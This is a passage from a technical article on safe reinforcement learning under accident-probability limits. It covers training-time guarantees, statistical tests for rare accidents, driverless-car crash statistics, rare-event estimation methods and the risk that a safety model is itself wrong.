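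$$c(\theta_{\text{new}}) \le (1-\alpha h)\,c(\theta).$$

A policy that starts within the limit therefore stays within it, and one that starts above it moves towards it.

In practice, the agent has to estimate $c$ and its gradient from $N$ runs per update. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability no policy exceeds the limit by more than a fixed amount. This overshoot consists of the systematic error of the estimates and a term that shrinks as $N$ grows. A designer who knows its size can subtract it from $\delta$ in advance. The proof also assumes that the gradient of the risk changes smoothly, that step sizes are small enough, that all estimates are bounded, and that at every update some direction satisfies the condition.

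#### The humanoid and the drone

They trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. The drone had to fly to targets that changed every five seconds while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. Each episode lasted 10 seconds, or 500 decisions for the humanoid and 1,000 for the drone. The last column of the table is $\delta$ times the number of full-length episodes that fit into training.

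| Task | Safety requirement | δ | Training steps | Violations if every policy is exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, balance point between the feet | 0.1 | 520 million | about 104,000 |
| Squatting | body at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 | 590 million | about 118,000 |
| Crawling | body and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.1 | 790 million | about 158,000 |
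| Drone flight | at least 0.1 m from obstacles and arena edge | 0.05 | 790 million | about 39,500 |

In all four tasks, the method broke the safety requirement in far fewer episodes than *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the widely used algorithm that supplied its proposed updates. Mestres and colleagues report that it earned a similar reward to PPO on walking and drone flight. On squatting, they also compared it with two established methods for capping expected cost. It was safer than both, and it earned more reward than one and a very similar reward to the other. PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended strongly on the task and they found no way to choose it beforehand.

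The trained policies worked on the real robots without further training. The humanoid squatted and crawled within its height limits, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles. These demonstrations did not measure an accident rate on hardware. Most of the requirements are proxies for accidents. For example, a drone 9 cm from an obstacle breaks the rule but does not crash.

#### The gap between the theorem and the robots

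Mestres and colleagues trained the policies using a cost for each unsafe step, with the equally divided threshold $\delta/(T+1)$, because training on the probability of a violation tended to stall learning. The sparse signal may have been the reason. They also added a smooth term that rewards the robot for keeping away from the edge of the safe region.

They also discounted later costs with $\gamma = 0.99$ because it worked better. They prove that this weakens the guarantee by an amount that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But over hundreds of steps, 0.99 is not close enough to 1 for the guarantee to be useful. Their formula gives upper bounds on the violation probability of about 3 for the humanoid and 115 for the drone, which are uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

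The settings of the training loop are just as far from the theory. In the squatting task, the agent made about 6,000 updates, with $\alpha = 0.00002$ and $h = 0.5$. With these settings, if the first policy breaks the limit, the theorem allows 94% of the excess to remain at the end of training. Under the theorem, estimating a violation probability to within 0.05 at every update, with 95% confidence over the whole training, would require about 8,500 complete runs per update. The agent used 4,096 segments, each about half a second long. The number of runs required to estimate the gradient also grows with the number of policy parameters, and this network has more than 160,000.

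Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the conditions on the number of runs and the step size, that they have no tight bounds on the systematic errors of their estimates, and that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The analysis also does not cover tightening the height limit from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during the crawling task. The experiments are good evidence that the method makes simulated robots safer, but the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for these policies.

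### Why strict limits starve learning

If learning can stall at limits of 5% and 10%, much stricter limits should make it even harder. An agent learns about its accident probability by comparing runs with and without an accident. Early in training, nearly every run may end in an accident, leaving nothing to compare. The same problem returns at the end of training under a strict limit, because almost no runs have accidents.

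A policy that just meets a limit of $10^{-5}$ has about one accident in 100,000 runs. In the corrected gradient formula, the other 99,999 runs contribute nothing. To estimate the accident probability to within 10%, the agent needs about 100 accidents, or ten million runs. That estimate applies only to the current policy, which the next update changes.

The primal-dual loop becomes unreliable for the same reason. At this limit, one accident raises the penalty on accidents as much as 99,999 safe runs lower it. A policy with twice the permitted risk still has a 13.5% chance of completing 100,000 runs without an accident, during which the loop keeps lowering the penalty as if the policy were safe. The agent then takes more risk until an accident happens, which raises the penalty in a single jump. Smaller updates make the jumps smaller but also make the loop slower to react.

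An agent has many accidents early in training. A critic can learn from them, but they may differ from the accidents a trained agent would have. An untrained robot falls off the bridge because it walks straight over the edge, whereas a well-trained one may fall only when a gust coincides with a patch of ice. The critic cannot learn how often the second kind of fall happens from examples of the first, however many it has.

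Designers can give the agent more to learn from by building in knowledge about risk. The critic used by Chen and colleagues assumes that risk depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the smooth cost used by Mestres and colleagues penalizes the robot for being near danger even before it breaks a rule. Both let the agent learn from near misses, but the policy's safety then depends on how accurate the assumed relation between near misses and accidents is.

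### Accidents during training

A limit on the trained policy does not apply while the agent is learning. In the navigation task by Chen and colleagues, an agent that collided in exactly 5% of episodes throughout training, which is the limit, would still have 12,500 collisions in 250,000 episodes. In simulation these collisions use only computing time, but on a real bridge the owner would lose a robot in each one before the first useful inspection.

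If the accident limit also covers training, the designer has to divide it over all the training runs. With a limit of 0.01 for 250,000 runs, each run may carry a risk of about $4\times10^{-8}$. An agent that obeys this limit has at least a 99% chance of finishing its training without an accident. If no accident occurs, the corrected gradient estimate is zero throughout training. An agent therefore cannot both respect a strict limit during training and learn what is dangerous from its own accidents. The table method by Lu and Yi has the same problem, because it needs thousands of samples of every action in every state, including the fatal ones.

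#### Starting from a safe policy

If the designer already has a policy within the limit, the agent can try to improve it without ever crossing the limit. A *log barrier* does this by adding a term to the objective. Writing $R(\theta)$ for the accident probability, the agent maximises

$$V(\theta)+\mu\log\big(\delta-R(\theta)\big).$$

The logarithm falls without bound as $R$ approaches $\delta$. It acts like a penalty on accidents with weight $\mu/(\delta-R)$, which rises near the limit. With $\delta = 0.01$, the weight is $200\mu$ at an accident probability of 0.005 and $1{,}000\mu$ at 0.009. Unlike the penalty in the primal-dual loop, this one rises before the agent breaks the limit. But to stay within the limit, the agent must take small enough steps and estimate its accident probability with an error smaller than the remaining gap. At 0.009, an estimate with a standard error of 0.0003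 takes about 100,000 runs, and about 900 of them would end in an accident. The barrier limits each policy's accident probability over one run, not the probability of an accident over the whole of training.

A *conservative safety critic* screens individual actions instead. It is trained to overestimate risk, and the agent rejects any action whose estimated risk is too high. If the estimate for each step is above the true hazard in every state, rejecting every action with an estimate above $\delta/T$ keeps a run within the limit by the union bound. But the critic has no data on states the agent has never visited, so only an assumption ensures that its estimates there are high enough. If they are high enough to exclude every unfamiliar action, the agent learns nothing new.

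#### Asking for help

A person who knows the danger can supply what the agent must not find out for itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell build their work on avoiding catastrophe around this idea. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some probability $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product

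$$\mu_1\,\mu_2\cdots\mu_T .$$

This is the survival probability $S_T$, with $\mu_t = 1-h_t$. Online learning theory usually measures success by the average loss per round, but a low average loss does not keep this product high. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds has an error rate of 0.1%, but if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, its probability of surviving is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

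Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an agent must keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. For intuition, suppose every section of a bridge has a safe side and a fatal side, with no pattern to which is which. The agent learns nothing about the next section from the earlier ones, so each section it crosses without asking halves its chance of survival. After seven such sections, the chance is below 1%.

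Their positive result requires a pattern that the agent can learn and assumes that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar situations. For example, if the safe side is always the one with the railing, the agent needs to ask the mentor only a few questions. It asks when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before and otherwise relies on the mentor's earlier answers, so it can approach the mentor's survival probability while asking less and less often. Their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics extends the approach to agents that also collect reward.

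The agent's safety therefore depends on the mentor's. A human operator who steers the inspection robot with a hazard of 0.0001 per step loses it on 9.5% of 1,000-step missions, and an agent that learns perfectly from this operator will do the same. The result also describes what happens as the number of rounds grows, but an owner with a limit of 0.01 needs a bound for a particular number of rounds. To get that bound, the owner has to know how many questions the agent will ask, how similar two situations must be for an old answer to apply, and how often the operator has an accident.

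## Checking a trained policy against the limit

A trained policy's accident probability can exceed the limit, so its owner needs to test the policy before relying on it. The simplest test is to run the policy many times and count the accidents. To show with 95% confidence that this probability is at most $\delta$, the owner needs about $3/\delta$ runs without an accident, which is about 300 runs for a limit of 0.01. For stricter limits, the owner needs methods that require fewer runs, but each of these methods relies on an assumption that the owner cannot confirm from the runs alone.

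### Counting runs without an accident

Suppose the inspection robot has an accident probability of $p$ per mission, and its missions are independent. The chance of $n$ missions without an accident is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is above $\delta$, this chance is below $(1-\delta)^n$. The owner picks a small number $\alpha$, often 0.05, as the largest acceptable chance of passing a policy that breaks the limit. The test then needs enough missions that

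$$(1-\delta)^n \le \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\delta)} \approx \frac{-\ln\alpha}{\delta}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, $-\ln\alpha$ is very close to 3. With $\delta = 0.01$, the exact formula gives 299 missions, or 299,000 steps, which take a little over eight hours at ten decisions per second. For 99% confidence, the owner needs 459 missions.

A robot that breaks the limit would pass a test at 95% confidence at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a robot that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. An owner who had good reason to think the robot dangerous before the test should still have some doubt after it passes.

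The test also rejects many policies that meet the limit.

| True accident probability per mission | Chance of passing the 299-mission test |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.24% |
| 0.01 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 22% |
| 0.001 | 74% |
| 0.0001 | 97% |

The best policy under an accident limit often has an accident probability exactly at the limit, and such a policy fails this test 95% of the time. The designer can train for a much stricter limit than the one the owner will test, or the owner can run a longer test that allows some accidents. For example, the owner could run 3,000 missions and accept up to 20 accidents. A policy at half the limit then passes about 92% of the time, and one exactly at the limit passes less than 4% of the time. But even the policy at half the limit would destroy about 15 robots during the test.

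The owner could instead test single steps against the per-step allowance of 0.00001. This takes about 300,000 steps without an accident, about as many as in 299 missions of 1,000 steps, because the allowance for a step is 1,000 times smaller than for a mission. Testing whole missions is better because the hazard can change during a mission. A test of 300,000 steps on the level walkway doesn't measure the risk on the ladder, and a test that stops every mission after 100 steps misses any accident that a low battery causes at step 900.

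For a limit of 0.01, the test therefore takes about 300 times as long as the operation that the limit covers. If the limit covers 100 million steps, the test takes about 30 billion. One robot would need 95 years, and 299 robots working at the same time would need almost four months.

### After an accident or a change of policy

One accident does not prove that the policy breaks the limit, but the owner then needs more missions. To allow up to $k$ accidents, the number of missions has to satisfy

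$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,\delta^i(1-\delta)^{n-i} \le \alpha .$$

The left side is the chance that a policy exactly at the limit has at most $k$ accidents. For a limit of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the test requires 299 missions if no accidents are allowed, 473 if one is allowed and 628 if two are allowed.

The owner has to choose $k$ before the test starts. Suppose the owner plans 299 missions, has one accident, and then extends the test to 473. A policy exactly at the limit can now pass in two ways, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

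Published methods for checking trained policies vary widely in strictness. The final check by Lu and Yi takes about 1.2 million runs for a limit of 1% and a margin of 0.25 percentage points, because their formula has to hold for any violation probability, including one near 50%, where counts vary most. Counts of rare accidents vary much less, so a binomial test can distinguish a risk of 0.75% from one of 1% in about 15,000 runs, with a 5% chance of error either way.

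*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule to train controllers for a flight to Mars and a rocket landing. It sorts the simulated runs from best to worst and checks whether the run at the required percentile meets the constraint. With a limit of 0.01 and 299 runs, this rule would allow two failures, and a policy exactly at the limit would pass 42% of the time. The rule may be adequate as a training signal, but an owner would need a stricter test before deployment.

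Retraining a policy resets its count of validation runs to zero because, as Lu and Yi point out, runs that validate one policy do not directly certify another. The retrained robot may avoid the fall that prompted the change but fall somewhere else. Only samples of the environment's transition probabilities, like those in Lu and Yi's table method, stay valid for every policy.

Some of the old evidence also remains valid if the developers change the policy only in certain situations, such as heavy gusts. The old and new policies behave identically until the first heavy gust, so the owner can still use the old missions to put an upper limit on the risk up to that point, and can concentrate new tests on missions with heavy gusts. After retraining a neural network, however, developers often cannot tell where its behaviour has changed.

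Testing many candidates creates a similar problem. If a designer trains 20 policies that are all exactly at the limit and gives each one 299 missions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 5%, the designer can allow each policy a twentieth of that, or 0.25%. Each policy then needs 597 accident-free missions, about twice as many as before.

### Road deaths and driverless fleets

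In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the accident-free formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table gives their results at 95% confidence and the time 100 cars would need, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the fleet has to demonstrate | Miles | Years |
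|---|---|---|
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, after a test without deaths | 275 million | 12.5 |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| A death rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | about 500 |
| A death rate 5% below that of human drivers | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 |

The last two rows assume the test should detect a real improvement 80% of the time. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a low death rate by test driving before releasing the cars. Less severe harms are easier to test because they are more common. The 275 million miles needed for deaths drops to 3.9 million for reported injuries.

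Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven almost the distance in the first row. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It also reported 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. A fleet with the national death rate would average 2.9 deaths over 270 million miles, and would have none about 5.3% of the time. Even with no deaths over that distance, the evidence that a fleet's death rate is below the national rate would therefore fall just short of 95% confidence. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

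The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Over 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5 per 100 million miles. This is far below the human rate of 23 for such crashes but about three times the national death rate, so these data don't establish how the fleet compares with human drivers on deaths alone.

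The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found significantly lower rates of injuries, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries than the human benchmarks over 56.7 million miles. Kusano and colleagues included only outcomes they could test statistically at that mileage, so they again did not report deaths as a separate category.

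Collecting much more data on human driving would barely make these comparisons more precise. Waymo's example has 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million driverless miles. Once the human data cover more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely changes the confidence interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of driverless crashes.

The mileage also combines many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo explains that splitting the data by version would reduce statistical power, and it relies on a separate approval process before each release. The record is therefore an average over versions, weighted by how far each one drove, and doesn't measure the latest version alone, which is the one passengers ride with.

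The results apply to the places where the cars drove. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of street and adjusts for how much the cars drive in each part of a city. The comparison leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day, and the cities in it have little snow. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts see it as a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

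The tester also has to decide which deaths count. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo generally includes any crash involving contact with its vehicle, regardless of fault, so this death would probably count if Dallas were one of the five areas in its data. A tester measuring how often the policy causes a death might exclude it. Either rule is defensible, but the tester has to choose one before the test, because a tester who decides after each death could keep the count at zero indefinitely.

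### Estimating a rare accident with fewer runs

Estimating an accident probability of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes ten million runs, nearly all of which end without an accident. A tester can avoid most of these runs by concentrating on the conditions that lead to accidents.

#### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester simulates a world in which accidents are more common, then corrects for the change. Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability of a run $\tau$ in the real conditions and $Q(\tau)$ its probability in the altered ones. Each accident in the altered simulation counts with weight $P(\tau)/Q(\tau)$, so the estimate from $n$ runs is

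$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{accident in run } \tau_i]\;\frac{P(\tau_i)}{Q(\tau_i)} .$$

The estimate is correct on average if every accident that can happen in the real conditions can also happen in the altered ones.

For example, a drone that passes a wall once, at a distance of 4.265 standard deviations of its position error, has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting it if the error is Gaussian. The tester can shift the simulated errors so that, on average, they carry the drone exactly to the wall. Half of the simulated flights then crash, and each crash gets a very small weight in the estimate. About 480 of these flights estimate the crash probability with the same 10% accuracy as ten million ordinary ones.

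The smaller number of flights is enough only if the tester knows where the dangers are. Suppose there is a second wall at the same distance on the other side. The true accident probability is then two in 100,000, but the shifted errors almost never carry the drone towards the second wall. The 480 flights still give an estimate of one in 100,000, and nothing in the results shows that half the risk is missing. The tester has to shift the errors towards one wall in some flights and towards the other wall in the rest, which requires knowing about both walls. The tester also has to know the distribution of the errors far into its tail, since the weights depend on it.

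#### Splitting the accident into stages

*Splitting* leaves the noise as it is and breaks the path to an accident into stages. For the inspection robot, the stages might be coming within a metre of the edge, coming within 20 cm, losing grip, getting one wheel over the edge, and falling. If $p_j$ is the probability of reaching stage $j$ from the one before it, the accident probability is

$$p = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5 .$$

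The tester simulates ordinary missions and saves the state of each one that reaches the first stage. The tester then starts new simulations from these saved states, with new random noise, saves the states of those that reach the second stage, and repeats this for the remaining stages. If there are five stages and a run has a 0.1 probability of reaching each next stage, the accident probability is one in 100,000. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 4,500 partial runs per stage, or 22,500 in total, as long as the partial runs are close to independent.

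Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state, so it doesn't work on a real robot. It also requires stages that most accidents pass through. If a section of the bridge can collapse under a robot that is far from the edge, the robot can fall without reaching the first stage, and the tester will probably miss this kind of accident.

#### Searching for failures

A tester can also search for situations in which the policy fails, without first estimating how often they occur. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this for a simulated humanoid and a simulated racing car in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They trained a failure predictor on weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often, and used it to choose difficult tests for the final version. They found catastrophic failures in minutes to hours, whereas random testing would have taken days.

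Using a predictor to choose test conditions can greatly reduce the number of missions needed to find a fall. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely combinations of weather and surface, and the inspection robot falls half the time in ten of them and never in the rest. Its accident probability is 0.0005 per mission, so random testing takes 2,000 missions on average to produce one fall. If a predictor ranks all ten among the 100 most dangerous combinations, random testing within those 100 takes 20 missions on average.

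A policy can fail in a test and still meet the limit, because the situation that made it fail may be extremely rare. To estimate the probability of a fall, the tester has to weight each fall by how often its conditions occur, as in importance sampling, and also test some of the other 9,900 combinations. If the predictor is poor, finding no failure is weak evidence that the policy meets the limit. The method by Uesato and colleagues works if the final agent fails in situations like those where its weaker versions failed. It would miss a fall on an icy patch in a gust if the earlier versions had all fallen before they reached ice.

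Testers can also take difficult situations from real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in the drivers' place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results suggest that the system would prevent many deaths that human drivers cause, but they don't cover accidents that only a machine would have.

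#### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Language models can receive billions of requests after release, far more than anyone can test beforehand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the probability that each test request produces a harmful answer, called the request's *elicitation probability*. For a specific answer, a tester can calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, even if the model would almost never give that answer.

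Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of requests. Suppose the largest probability is one in a million among 1,000 requests, one in 100,000 among 10,000, and one in 10,000 among 100,000. If the pattern continues, the largest among ten million requests will be about one in a hundred, and the tester can forecast this without sending that many. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

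The forecast assumes that users will send the same mix of requests as the testers and that the trend continues beyond the observed range. People who deliberately seek harmful answers can make the first assumption false. The same approach could work for the inspection robot, with its smallest distance from the edge on each mission replacing the elicitation probability. But as with safety margins, a forecast that assumes Gaussian tails can greatly underestimate the risk if the tails are heavier.

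### When the model itself is wrong

A calculated risk of one in a billion is worth little if the model behind it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this objection as a formula. Let $X$ be the accident and $A$ the event that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A).$$

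The calculation supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the accident probability if the argument is sound. With $P(X \mid A) = 10^{-9}$ and $P(\neg A) = 10^{-3}$, the total depends almost entirely on what happens if the argument is flawed. If the accident probability is then 0.01, the total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 0.01\times 0.001 \approx 10^{-5},$$

which is 10,000 times the calculated risk. A more precise calculation that lowered the first term to $10^{-12}$ would leave this total practically unchanged.

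A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so $P(X \mid \neg A)$ may be small. If it is one in a million, the total is only two in a billion. But nobody can calculate $P(X \mid \neg A)$ from the model in question. Ord and colleagues discuss the risk of a disaster at a particle collider, where there is no record of past disasters. In safe reinforcement learning, the flaw could be a programming error, an assumption of Gaussian noise when the real noise has heavy tails, or a false theorem like the one on stochastic barrier functions that So and colleagues refuted. Simulation does not remove the problem. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the credibility of their guarantees depends on how accurate the simulator is and how well the assumed uncertainty represents the real uncertainty.

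The objection has less force against moderate limits, because a few tests on the real machine can expose a serious flaw. Suppose the inspection robot has a calculated accident probability of 0.005 per mission. The owner thinks that the model has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case the probability would be 0.2. The total is

$$0.95\times0.005 + 0.05\times0.2 = 0.01475,$$

which exceeds the limit of 0.01. If the robot then completes 20 real missions without an accident, the chance that the model is wrong in this way falls from 5% to about 0.07%, because a robot with an accident probability of 0.2 would survive 20 missions only 1.2% of the time. The total falls to about 0.0051, well within the limit. For a limit of one in a billion, even a flaw that raises the risk to one in a million would matter, and no practical number of missions could reveal it.

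Designers can also add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the same model. If the robot wears a tether that fails to hold one fall in 1,000, the probability of a fatal accident drops from 0.01475 to about 0.000015. The reduction is much smaller if the same event can cause both the fall and the tether's failure. If one fall in ten happens because the structure that holds the tether gives way, the accident probability is at least about 0.0015, roughly a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent.

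Monitoring can reveal a wrong model before an accident does, because near misses are more common than accidents. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will come within 20 cm of the edge on one mission in ten, but it does so on 15 of the first 50. If the model were right, the chance of 15 or more would be less than one in 10,000, so the owner should stop the robot and find out why. Monitoring helps only if near misses come before most accidents and the robot has a safe way to stop.

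Owners can also deploy a system in stages. An owner might start with 30 missions and continue to 300 and then 3,000 if there are no accidents. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the accident probability then falls from about 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for driverless cars before widespread use, with shared liability and rules that regulators plan to revise as evidence arrives. During the first stage, people near the machine bear a risk that nobody has yet shown to be within the limit, though staging restricts how many people bear it and for how long.

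### What to ask about a claimed limit

Someone who has to judge a claim such as "the probability of a fatal accident is below 1%" can ask five questions:

- What event does the claim cover? The definition should state whether it includes deaths that other people cause, and the testers should have fixed it before they counted anything.
- Over what horizon does the limit hold? A limit per mission allows far more risk than the same number for the robot's whole service life.
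- How many copies share the limit? If 1,000 robots each have a 1% chance of an accident, the owner should expect about ten accidents.
- In what environment did the developers calculate or measure the probability? Evidence from dry city streets does not support a claim about snow or freeways.
- What is the evidence? For a test, the answer should give the number of runs and accidents with the current version of the policy, the stopping rule, and the number of other policies that the developers tried. For a calculation, it should say what happens if the model is wrong and which safeguards would still work.
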